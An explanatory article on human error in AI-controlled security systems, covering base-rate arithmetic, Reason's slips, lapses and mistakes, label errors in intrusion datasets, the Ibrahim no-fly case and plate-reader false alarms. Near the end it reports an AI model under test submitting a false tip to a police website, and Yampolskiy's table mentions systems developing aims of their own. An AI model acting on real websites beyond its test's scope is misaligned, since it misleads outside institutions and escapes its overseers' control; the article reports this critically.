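# Human error in AI-controlled security systems: data, software, tampering and maintenance

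## What an AI-controlled security system is and what counts as human error

An AI-controlled security system is one in which a learned model scores events as threatening or harmless and the score triggers a response, such as blocking a file, alerting a guard or dispatching police. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. Examples of these systems include malware detectors, filters that keep automated traffic off websites, cameras that look for guns, face and number-plate matching, and missile-warning systems. People supply the data for these systems, write their software, protect the code and pay for the upkeep. A mistake in any of that work can lead the system to make a wrong decision.

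*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces automated intrusion detection, which means searching a computer's own records for break-ins, to a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. Anderson proposed looking for computer use that was abnormal in time of day, frequency or volume. Later researchers divided the field into systems that flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine and systems that flag behaviour someone has declared undesirable in advance. By 1988, some researchers wanted systems that could respond to intrusions without supervision.

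### One decision from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an employee opens an email attachment on an office laptop, and the attachment starts a second program in the background, which contacts an unfamiliar internet address. Monitoring software on the laptop logs which program started the other, when, under whose account, and the address it contacted. The vendor's engineers chose what the software records, and the company's administrators chose which machines run it. If the administrators had left out this laptop, no later step could make up for the omission.

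Code written by data engineers then converts the log entry into a row of numbers that a model can process. Their code may also check the address against reference data, meaning lists that a system compares with live input. Here, the list contains addresses that earlier victims have reported. Outside suppliers often maintain such lists. The vendor's data scientists built the model by collecting old log entries, asking analysts to label each one harmful or harmless, and training the model to reproduce the labels. For this entry, the model returns a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

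Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the system treats an event as a threat. Lowering the threshold reduces missed threats (real threats treated as harmless) but produces more false alarms (harmless events treated as threats). Suppose the company's security team sets it at 0.90. When an event scores above that, a rule cuts the laptop off from the network, unless the laptop belongs to a group that the team has exempted. Security engineers write the rule and its exemptions. Managers decide whether the cut happens immediately or waits for human review (a check by a person before or after a decision takes effect), and how many people to hire for that work.

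After the response, an analyst in the security operations centre, where staff monitor alerts, marks the alert as real or false. The vendor uses these verdicts as labels to train the next version of the model, which its release engineers send to customers. An analyst's wrong verdict can therefore lead to a wrong score on someone else's laptop months later. This means that development continues while the system is in use. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) count every modification of a system in use as maintenance, and they treat maintenance as development, open to the same faults.

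### Wrong, missing and steered decisions

The decision about the laptop can be wrong, as when the system isolates a harmless machine or ignores an infected one. The decision can also fail to happen because the monitoring software crashes, the network link drops, or the alert joins a queue that nobody opens. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, measures unopened alerts with the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which no one reached a decision. Somebody else can also make the decision in the owner's place, such as an intruder who has added the hidden program to the list of exempted software.

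When no decision arrives, the outcome depends on a setting that someone chose in advance or neglected to choose. A system that fails open lets everything through when it breaks, and one that fails closed blocks everything. Neither setting is safe in every case. An email filter that fails closed delays a company's email for an hour, but an exit door controlled by face matching that fails closed may trap people in a burning building. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of failure would do. They also distinguish failures that produce a warning from those that do not. A filter that fails open without a warning is dangerous because the failure looks the same as a day without attacks.

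A steered decision is usually also wrong from the owner's point of view. Ordinary wrong decisions tend to be spread over many events, so a test on a large sample will find them. But an intruder may need only one exemption for one program, and if every other decision stays correct, the system's overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Why small errors matter when threats are rare

Even a small human error can do harm in such a system, because real threats usually make up a tiny part of what it examines. If 10 of 1,000,000 events are threats, a system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 10 true alerts and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alerts will be real, although it classifies about 99.9% of all events correctly.

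*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With p for the share of events that are threats, it reads:

share of alerts that are real = (p × catch rate) ÷ (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

When p is very small, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Suppose a batch of mislabelled training examples raises that rate in the invented system from 0.1% to 0.2%. The analysts then receive 1,000 extra false alarms per million events, and the share of real alerts halves, to 0.5%. If the catch rate instead falls from 99% to 90%, the share drops only from 0.98% to 0.89%. But the system then misses about one more threat in every million events, without any sign of it in the analysts' queue. That may well do more harm than the extra false alarms.

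Axelsson made this calculation for a small network producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touched ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to react to them. These figures rest on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective, but later measurements also found that few alerts are real. The 2026 survey of alert screening cites one large security operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), which uses data from a working centre, describes a substantial part of analysts' workload as unnecessary because so few alerts are real.

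*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a much better figure. Of the 1,088 alerts that customers graded, across 208 organisations, 80.1% were correct. This contradicts the earlier arithmetic less than it seems to, because customers graded only a sparse and uneven selection of alerts, and the detector was probably working where attacks are no longer rare. Microsoft's experts judged its alerts by what they added to incidents that already had some. A common cause of false alarms was harmless administrative work that resembled an attack. An earlier screening step can therefore raise p, which makes a much larger share of alerts correct. Errors by the people who built that step still count, since a threat discarded there never reaches the better detector.

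### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A false alarm is not necessarily the result of human error, so the term needs a definition. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) acknowledges that no agreed definition exists and cites several, including Petersen's, which describes an error as a significant deviation from a required or expected standard of performance. James Reason, a University of Manchester psychologist whose categories are used in many fields, based his definition on intention instead. His 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, counts as errors the occasions when a planned sequence of mental or physical activity fails to achieve its goal for some reason other than chance.

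A human error is an action or omission by a person that departs from what they intended or from what reasonable care required, given what could be known at the time. Security systems need both criteria because errors include pressing the wrong key despite being careful and carrying out a careless decision exactly as intended.

Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies errors by how an intended action fails. Involuntary movements are not errors, because the person did not intend to act. If an intended action does not go as planned, the person has made a slip or a lapse. If it goes as planned but misses its goal, the plan was inadequate and the person has made a mistake.

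A slip is a failure of attention while carrying out an action. For example, an administrator means to set the threshold at 0.90 but types 0.09, and the system isolates half the laptops in the building. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a police clerk intends to take a recovered car off the list of stolen vehicles, answers the telephone, and forgets to remove it. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. For example, a team that believes lighting makes no difference trains a gun-detecting camera on daylight footage and installs it in a car park that people use at night. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm, as when an engineer skips the required test of an update because the release is late.

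Authorities classify violations differently. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in a scheme that *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies to industrial accidents, separates them from errors because they are intentional. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, lists them with slips, lapses and mistakes among the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system. The wider grouping is more useful for security systems, since a missing test lets the same flaws through whether the engineer forgot it or chose to leave it out. However, it fits awkwardly when a guard rightly breaks a badly written rule in an emergency. The guard has committed a violation but has not fallen short of reasonable care, and so has made no error. Sabotage is easier to separate from error. Someone who lowers a camera's sensitivity to let an accomplice in has carried out a sound plan with full attention,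 which makes the act tampering, a deliberate and unauthorised change to a system's data, model, code or equipment.

Different kinds of error call for different remedies. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) applies Reason's scheme to people who label training data, and separates labellers who never formed a correct idea of a category from those who did but still choose the wrong label. Better instructions help a labeller who does not know what an attack looks like, but do little for one who knows and clicks the wrong button. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) classes a programmer's typing error as a slip, a misremembered name for a piece of code as a lapse, and a badly designed algorithm as a mistake. Mistakes are the hardest to catch. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that they can go unnoticed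 for long periods and remain open to debate even after someone has found them. By Reason's account, omissions are the most common errors, because people can fail to plan a necessary step, forget it, leave it out while doing the task, or fail to notice in the final check that it is missing.

### Errors that wait

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) also divided human failures by when they cause harm. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate effect, typically those of pilots, control-room staff and other people at the controls. Latent failures, which Reason later renamed latent conditions, are weaknesses that result from an earlier decision and do no harm until something triggers them. They come mostly from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, who may be far away and may have left long before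 the accident.

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) describes how wartime pilots landing the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Force, found that the two controls had identical switches, which were placed together and used one after the other during the busiest minutes of the flight. The pilot's slip was the active error, and the switch panel was the latent condition. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the gear lever and a wedge shape to the flap lever, and these errors almost disappeared.

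In security software, a rule often does the job of the switch panel. Suppose a company's backup program sets off a false alarm every night, so an analyst exempts it from detection. The exemption causes no trouble for two years, until an intruder gives a malicious program the same name. *The Exclusion Ratchet: False-Positive Suppression Accumulates and Persists in Detection Rule Repositories* (2026) describes such leftover exemptions as widespread in the rule collections that security teams maintain.

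The analyst did not necessarily make an error. Reason held that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". If the exemption was narrow, had an end date and rested on the best information then available, the analyst met the standard of care, and any error was made by whoever later let the end date pass. If the rule matched on the program's name alone when the software offered a stricter match, there is a strong case for calling it a mistake. Either way, the latent condition is a state of the system, and human error is only one way it can arise. Reason saw an advantage in such weaknesses because people can search for an old exemption and remove it before anything happens, whereas nobody can predict every slip.

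### From error to fault to failure

Software engineers describe the same delay as a chain. A person's error leaves a fault, which is a flaw in code, a database or a configuration. Once something activates the fault, it causes a failure, which means the system doesn't behave as people expect. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) followed this chain backwards through 374 defect records at a large software company. In one record, users complained that notifications never appeared on their screens. The code was correct, but someone had set the variable notification_shown to 1 instead of 0 in a configuration file, so the program treated the notifications as already shown. In a security product, the same one-character error could hide an alert.

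The company's other cases include a database missing a row that the program needed and a server installed without its search component. All of these looked to the user like bugs in the code. Goruslu argues that a symptom rarely reveals its cause, so an organisation that repairs only symptoms will aim its prevention efforts at the wrong people.

Avižienis and colleagues use "error" differently, to mean a wrong internal state of the machine, which causes confusion between the two literatures. A fault causes the error, and the error may or may not lead to a failure visible outside the machine. A burst of radiation can produce such an error with no person involved. Their sequence is compatible with Goruslu's: a person acts, a flaw remains, the flaw puts the machine into a wrong state, and the machine makes a wrong decision. The sequence can stop at any point. Many faults stay dormant for the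 life of a system, and a later step may overwrite a wrong state before it affects anyone.

Under their scheme, an omission is a human-made fault just as a wrong act is, which matters when nobody carries out maintenance. An outside attack also normally needs a vulnerability, which is an existing internal fault. In their example, a programmer who means no harm leaves out a check on the length of a program's input, and the intrusion happens only because an intruder then exploits that gap with harmful intent.

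### Yampolskiy's table

The chain follows a single failure from origin to effect. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted failures by origin in a table with two rows for timing and four columns for cause. He was thinking mainly of future systems far more capable than a malware detector, and some of the entries reflect this focus.

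| | On purpose | By mistake | From the environment | Arising independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Insider sabotage; deliberately unsafe training data | Bugs in the code; badly weighted or misdirected goals | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system develops aims of its own |
| After deployment | Hacking; deliberately false information | Bugs that testing missed; misread or ill-considered commands | A cosmic ray or hardware defect flips a bit | An advanced system changes itself; a system picks up bad behaviour from bad data |

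Tampering fits the table best, with sabotage during development in the upper left cell and hacking in the one below it. But each cell covers only one cause, so a break-in belongs in two cells if a mistake, such as a careless password or unchecked input, let the hacker in. The hacking goes in one and the mistake goes in another, under "by mistake".

Software errors belong in the "by mistake" column of Yampolskiy's table, but it is harder to choose a row for them, because a bug written before deployment may not misclassify an event until a year after deployment. Yampolskiy lists bugs in the pre-deployment row and undetected bugs in the post-deployment row, so a bug's place depends on whether one dates it by its origin or by its effect.

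Data errors fall into several of Yampolskiy's categories. Deliberately bad training data goes under "on purpose". An honest labelling error should go under "by mistake", before deployment, though Yampolskiy's examples there concern code, goals and design. His only example of unintentionally bad data, IBM's Watson picking up swear words, is listed among dangers that arise independently, even though people chose what Watson read. Outdated records are also hard to classify, because they may have been correct when they were made. An entry for a stolen car, for example, becomes wrong when the police recover the car.

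Yampolskiy's table has no separate category for maintenance. Suppose a city buys a camera system and then cuts the money for retraining its model, and accuracy declines as the streets change, which engineers call drift. The cut was deliberate, but the table's "on purpose" column covers sabotage and crime. "Environment" doesn't fit either, because it covers cosmic rays, although the change did come from the surroundings. The nearest fit is "by mistake, after deployment", but that covers flaws that were present all along, and this system had none when it went into service.

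Part of the trouble is that the table classifies acts only by whether they were deliberate, when they should also be classified by whether the person meant harm. Avižienis and colleagues make both distinctions, so they have a category for deliberate decisions made without intent to harm. They say these decisions generally result from trade-offs, including economic ones. The city's budget cut and the engineer's skipped test belong in this category.

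The division by timing is harder to repair. Yampolskiy admits that it is not clear-cut and that problems can enter at both stages. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, find openings for attack at every stage from requirements to maintenance. *The AI Risk Repository*, a larger successor, has the same weakness. In it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted those with enough detail by cause, intent and timing. They placed 13% before deployment and 62% after, with the remainder spanning both or unspecified, but they concede that modern systems go through repeated cycles of release, monitoring and retraining. If its makers retrain a malware model every week, each retraining comes after one deployment and before the next. The percentages also reflect what authors have chosen to write about, not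 how often each kind of failure occurs.

### Is every machine failure a human error?

Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. A sceptic can object that none should be attributed to AI systems, because people chose the data, wrote the code, set the threshold and bought the machine, so every error it makes results from an earlier human one.

Data support the premise. Reason examined an analysis of 180 incident reports from nuclear power plants, which identified 387 root causes. Human performance accounted for 52% of them, design deficiencies for 33% and manufacturing deficiencies for 7%, so at least 92% were man-made. But only about 8% began with the plants' operators. Reason had to divide the figures further to draw a lesson from them, which was that most of the causes lay in maintenance and management decisions. The label "human" alone would not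 have shown a plant where to spend money. A term that covers every failure does not distinguish the failures that better work would have prevented from the rest. Some researchers even doubt that "human error" explains accidents at all, rather than assigning blame for them.

Reasonable care separates human error from other failures by comparing what a person did with what someone in that position could have known and done. If a malware detector misses an attack that uses a new technique, the detector has failed, but no one has made an error if its makers tested it properly against known methods. If researchers had published the technique six months earlier and the customer had never installed the vendor's update for it, the detector would fail in the same way, but the customer's omission would be a human error. What people could have known includes what they would have learned from checks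 they should have made, so a team that never tested its camera at night cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know the camera worked poorly in the dark.

The same reasoning applies to the invented system with its 1,000 false alarms. Any detector that separates threats from harmless events imperfectly will misjudge some of each, and Axelsson points out that loosening the criteria to catch more intrusions also flags more innocent activity. Designers who measured a false alarm rate of 0.1% and told the buyer about it have made no error when the thousandth false alarm arrives. A buyer who knew that only 1% of the alerts would be real and still connected them directly to armed police very likely has made one. This also answers the strongest form of the objection, that someone decided to rely on a fallible machine in the first place, because that decision may have been careful or careless.

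Applying this test takes judgment because, as Read and colleagues observe, calling something an error means deciding what the correct path was. They describe a line of research that judges a decision by the knowledge, aims and constraints of the person who made it. Hindsight makes this harder. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers assume a terrible result must have come from a monumental blunder, when the cause was often a commonplace slip. People who make errors do not always deserve blame, and Reason reports that investigators judged some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance blameless. Where the losses are serious, Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide whether someone lacked the competence for the work, and they extend the question to whole organisations. The standard also rises with the stakes, since Reason ties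 the duty of care to the danger of the work. Leaving an update untested for a day may be reasonable for a filter that keeps automated traffic off a ticket shop, but indefensible for a system that warns of missiles.

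## Errors in data: unknown origin, wrong labels and outdated records

To judge whether someone took reasonable care over a system's data, one has to know what was wrong with the data. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed them and when. Accuracy is whether the data are true. Integrity is whether they have remained unchanged since someone entered or approved them.

A record can have accuracy, provenance or integrity without the others. If a police clerk logs in under her own name and lists the wrong number plate as stolen, the record is false even though its origin is fully documented. It also has full integrity if nobody alters it afterwards. An anonymous caller who reports the right plate supplies an accurate record with almost no provenance.

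The US intelligence community defines integrity more loosely, making it depend partly on provenance and conformity with rules. Its definition, which NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025) quote in their guidance on securing AI data, includes the narrower sense, freedom from unexpected change, only for data in transit. The narrower sense is more useful here because it matches what the usual tool, a cryptographic hash, can test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It cannot detect a record that was already false when the hash was computed.

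Unknown origin is a fault even when the data are correct. Suppose a customer complains that a supplier's list of malicious internet addresses includes a harmless one, which was copied from a five-year-old list. If the supplier recorded where each entry came from, its staff can find and check everything else copied from the old list. Otherwise, they can correct that one address but have to guess about the rest.

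### Training data and the making of labels

The files used to train a malware detector come without labels. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because labeling the files reliably would require the kind of detector that developers need the labels to build. Developers therefore often submit each file to VirusTotal, which runs it through many antivirus products, and label the file malicious if enough of the products flag it.

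Antivirus products disagree with one another, and their results change over time. Very few may detect a new piece of malware on its first day, while most detect it a month later, so a team that labels it on the first day may train the model to treat it as harmless. Waiting until the results settle gives better labels, but the model then learns about new attacks late. Counting the results as votes also assumes that they are independent. If ten products took their result from the same shared feed, they would provide only one independent vote.

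Researchers often label network traffic by timetable. They stage attacks on a test network and label everything the attacking machine sends during a scheduled period, such as two to three o'clock, as an attack. This mislabels the machine's ordinary traffic, and if the attack failed to start, it mislabels everything sent in that period.

Because threats are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make much of the data labelled malicious wrong. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 files contains 1,000 malicious ones. The labellers get all of those right but also mark 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless files as malicious, which adds 999 wrong labels. Almost half of the files labelled malicious are then harmless, although 99.9% of all the labels are correct.

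The harm depends on how similar the 999 files are. If they are unrelated, they may share no pattern for the model to learn, and it will learn mainly from the real threats. If they are all versions of one company's installer, the model will learn to treat that installer as malware and block it on every customer's machines.

An ordinary test may not reveal the wrong labels, because developers usually take the test files from the same collection as the training files. A perfect detector would flag only 1,000 of the 1,999 files marked malicious, so it would seem to catch about 50% of threats. A detector that had learned all the labellers' errors would seem to catch 100%.

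Labelling malicious files as harmless can cause missed threats rather than false alarms, even when the errors are a tiny share of the data. If the labellers marked 100 of the 1,000 malicious files as harmless, those files would make up 0.01% of the harmless set. But if all 100 belonged to one family of malware, the model would learn to classify that family as harmless.

Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand where possible, for example in a random sample. The result depends heavily on which files are sampled. In the invented collection, 1,000 files from the whole would include about one wrong label, whereas 100 files from the malicious set would include about 50. They also warn against dropping files with uncertain labels from the test data. These files are likely to be the hard cases, so a test without them is easier than the real work.

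### How much published results owed to bad data

Arp and colleagues measured how often such problems affect research. They chose 30 papers that used machine learning, published over ten years at four leading security conferences, and checked each one for ten common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. When a case was unclear, they decided in the paper's favour.

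| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet | 90% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in use, such as later events | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself | More than half |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system under realistic conditions | More than half |
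| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen figure hides failures that matter in use | More than half |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 17% to 50% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a feature unrelated to the threat | 17% to 50% |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune thresholds on the test data | 17% to 50% |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is no fair comparison with simpler methods | 17% to 50% |
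| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare threats are | 17% to 50% |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls, and the text discussed only 22% of the instances. The researchers also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own work, though on average they agreed with only 63% of the specific findings. The range for label inaccuracy is probably too low, because the reviewers counted a pitfall only if it was clear from the paper, its data or its code, and wrong labels are rarely visible there.

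To measure how much such faults change results, Arp and colleagues trained two existing Android malware detectors on two sets of apps. Both sets contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in one set and from Google Play in the other. The better detector caught 96.4% of the malware when the origins were mixed and 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play, though its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The other detector's catch rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%.

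The researchers found the reason by checking which features the model relied on. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. The model had partly learned to recognise the shop instead of the malware. This can happen even when every label is correct, because the fault lies in how people assembled the collection. Researchers who use the common public archive of Android apps can make this mistake without noticing. Most of the archive comes from Google Play, but an app that at least ten antivirus products flag has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese shop. A record of each app's shop makes the imbalance easy to find.

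Another experiment used a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network of three computers and nine other connected devices. A detector built from several neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. In the recording, all harmless activity seemed to halt when the attack began, so almost any method would have noticed it. Arp and colleagues therefore do not conclude that counting packets would stop Mirai outside the experiment, and success on such data is poor evidence that a detector works.

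The best-documented label errors are in CIC-IDS2017, a dataset that many researchers have used to train and compare intrusion detectors. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded its traffic on a test network over five days in 2017. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the raw recordings for *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021). The program that grouped packets into connections had ended some connections too early, so the leftover packets became separate, meaningless connections with their own labels. Other connections were labelled as attacks although they carried nothing harmful. The corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez et al., 2022) reports duplicated and misordered packets, as well as an attack that the original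 labels had missed.

These findings are old and concern research prototypes rather than products on sale in 2026, but their lessons still appear in current advice. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods, advises researchers to read the list of ten pitfalls before designing an experiment and rates this as more valuable than any amount of extra tuning. The advice would be unnecessary if the pitfalls had disappeared, but it doesn't measure how common they still are.

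### Reference data and the Ibrahim case

A model learns from many examples, so it may average out an error in its training data. A single wrong entry in the reference data, however, produces a wrong decision every time the system finds a match for it.

In November 2004 an FBI agent in San Jose filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He wanted her on four lists: one that visa officers consult, one for extra screening at airports, and those shared with Canada and Australia. The form asked which lists she should *not* be on, but he ticked those four and left the boxes for the no-fly list and a border inspection database empty. Ibrahim was therefore added to those two lists. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what happened, and a less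 heavily redacted text from the US Department of Justice shows the boxes on the form.

The judge compared this to a surgeon amputating the wrong digit. But in Reason's scheme it was a mistake rather than a slip, because the agent ticked the boxes he intended to tick after misunderstanding the instructions. Asking him to check the form would have achieved little, since he would have misread it again. A form on which a tick meant "include" would have removed the source of confusion, much as Chapanis's rubber wheel did for the B-17's landing gear. A clerk who telephoned to ask whether he meant to ban her from flying would probably have caught the error too.

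On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The airline found her on the no-fly list, had to refuse her, and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Everyone after the agent followed the list. The government later conceded that she had never been a threat.

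None of this involved a learned model. But if the airport had used face matching, the system would have relied on the same list, and a more accurate system would only have identified her more reliably.

Officials took her off the no-fly list the same day, but a central database exported names to separate lists at other agencies. The court found that correcting the central entry would not automatically delete the exported copies. In the judge's words, bad information could spread "like a bad credit report that will never go away". In December 2005 officials removed her from the list for extra screening, and at about the same time someone added her to the Australian and Canadian lists. Nobody at the trial explained why. Officials removed her from the central database in September 2006, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May. The trial record does not show whether the other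 lists were changed to match.

Missing information about a record's origin also caused problems. In January 2005 an official in the State Department's visa office described a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, that were waiting to be revoked because of FBI entries with "virtually no derogatory information". The entries showed which agency had supplied them but not why, so the visa office could not judge whether they were reliable. To learn the basis for each entry, staff had to telephone the agent on the case, and they had no time for that. The office decided to treat the opening of an investigation as sufficient grounds for revocation.

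The agent learned of his error in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath almost nine years after he had filled in the form. In a later ruling on legal fees, the court held that neither the error nor his long ignorance of it was reasonable. The ruling fits the standard of reasonable care, because an organisation cannot expect people to stop making errors it never tells them about.

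Ibrahim has never been allowed back into the United States, but the government gave other grounds for refusing her visas, some of them secret. The judge found that she had good reason to suspect the wrong boxes had caused the refusals, and that the government had given her no way to rule this out, but he did not find that they had caused them.

### Number plates, misread or out of date

Number-plate cameras use a learned model to turn a photograph into letters and digits, which a computer compares with a list of plates that police are looking for. A false alarm can therefore come from a misread plate or from an error in the list.

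In July 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a car reviewer who was test-driving a Range Rover. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) reports that a camera from Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers to police forces, had wrongly marked the car as stolen. According to *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* (Kalmowitz, 2026), the officers told the couple in the car that police in Minneapolis would have approached with guns drawn. "Wrongly marked as stolen" could describe either a misread plate or a wrong entry in the list of stolen cars, and a sharper camera would help only with misread plates.

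Unruh (2026), in *Enduring Indignity*, summarises cases collected by the Institute for Justice, a US legal advocacy group. In one, a camera misread a digit on a licence plate and officers ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint. In three others, all in Colorado, officers had put a driver's plate on a list by mistake and the driver was stopped repeatedly. A collection of complaints cannot show how common either kind of error is, but the repeated stops show that stopping an innocent driver does not by itself correct the list.

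Misreading gets more attention, partly because the numbers look so large. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, applies the company's claim of 99% accuracy to 20 billion vehicles scanned a month and calculates 200 million mistakes a month. Very few of those would lead to a stop, because a misread plate raises an alert only if the wrong reading matches a plate on the list. If one misreading in 10,000 matched, there would still be 20,000 false alarms a month, a large number to send armed officers to. Misreading a plate that is on the list also lets a stolen car pass.

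Outdated entries in a list of stolen cars cause false alerts even when cameras read every plate correctly. Suppose the list holds 10,000 plates and 2% are outdated because officers recovered the cars but nobody deleted the entries. If cameras read each listed plate once, they raise 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are wrong.

The real share of wrong alerts is likely to be higher than 2%, because owners drive their recovered cars while thieves hide stolen ones, strip them or change their plates. If only a tenth of the 9,800 cars that are still missing passed a camera, there would be 980 correct alerts and 200 wrong ones, so 17% of all alerts would be wrong. An owner who drives past a camera every day sets off another wrong alert each time until someone removes the car's entry. Officers make the harm worse when they treat a match as proof, as they have in wrongful arrests after face matches.

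### Live input that is incomplete or not real

Live input is the data that sensors, logs and people send to a system while it is running. There is less time to check it than to check a training set or a list, because the system has to decide at once.

Data may also be incomplete. When Ibrahim's daughter, a US citizen, tried to fly in for the trial in December 2013, screeners matched her to a record about whether foreigners may enter the country, which does not apply to citizens. Officers worked out within six minutes that she was probably a citizen, but the airline's data did not include citizenship, so they asked for an extra check. The subject line of the message to the airline mentioned a possible request not to let her board, and she missed the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California attributed this to a government error that was quickly corrected.

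Live input can also change meaning while looking the same. NSA, CISA and partner agencies give the example of an upstream supplier that switches a measurement from miles to kilometres. The numbers are correct and properly transmitted, but the model still treats them as miles. Correct rows can also cause harm if they are duplicated. In 2025, duplicate rows in a Cloudflare feature file disrupted much of the company's network.

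Test data that reach a live system are harder to recognise, because they are made to look real. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet attack under way. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars and found no missiles. The US General Accounting Office's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* traced the alarm to a test scenario that had got into the live warning computers. NORAD afterwards set up a separate site for testing. Its 1979 computers contained no learned model, but a model in their place would have been no better able to tell a realistic exercise from an attack.

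In a similar incident in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that its maker Anthropic was testing, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. Here the test and the live system were on different organisations' computers. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic (2026) described the incident and other cases in which its models acted on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

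The tip site was not AI-controlled, but it belongs here because the police received the product of a test through the same form as a witness's tip, with nothing to mark it as a test. The Philadelphia police could not have known that there was a test, whereas the people who received the false data at NORAD could walk over to the people who ran the test there.

If there was a human error, it was the decision to give a model under test access to the live internet without blocking it from submitting other people's online forms, rather than the text the model wrote. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a precaution it could have taken beforehand. The danger of mixing tests with live systems had been on the public record since 1979, though a model that submits murder tips is a less obvious hazard than a tape of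 a missile attack.

### What safeguards catch and what they miss

The simplest safeguard is to publish each dataset with a record of who collected it, when, how they chose the labels, and what they left out. With such a record, users of the Android collections would have known that the malicious and harmless apps came from different app stores. But a dataset's creators can only document what they know. CIC-IDS2017 was published with a description of its attacks and their timetable, yet its errors remained until other researchers re-examined the raw recordings.

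Signed records protect data only after they are written down. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend that the original version of a dataset carry a digital signature, that anyone who revises it sign the revision, and that the history be kept in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developers should stop the run and audit the whole database. These measures make unauthorised changes visible and show whom to ask about changes made in good faith. They do not catch a statement that was false when its author signed it, so a digital signature on Ibrahim's form would have been genuine despite the error. The agencies quote a warning that such information alone does not let anyone determine whether content is "true".

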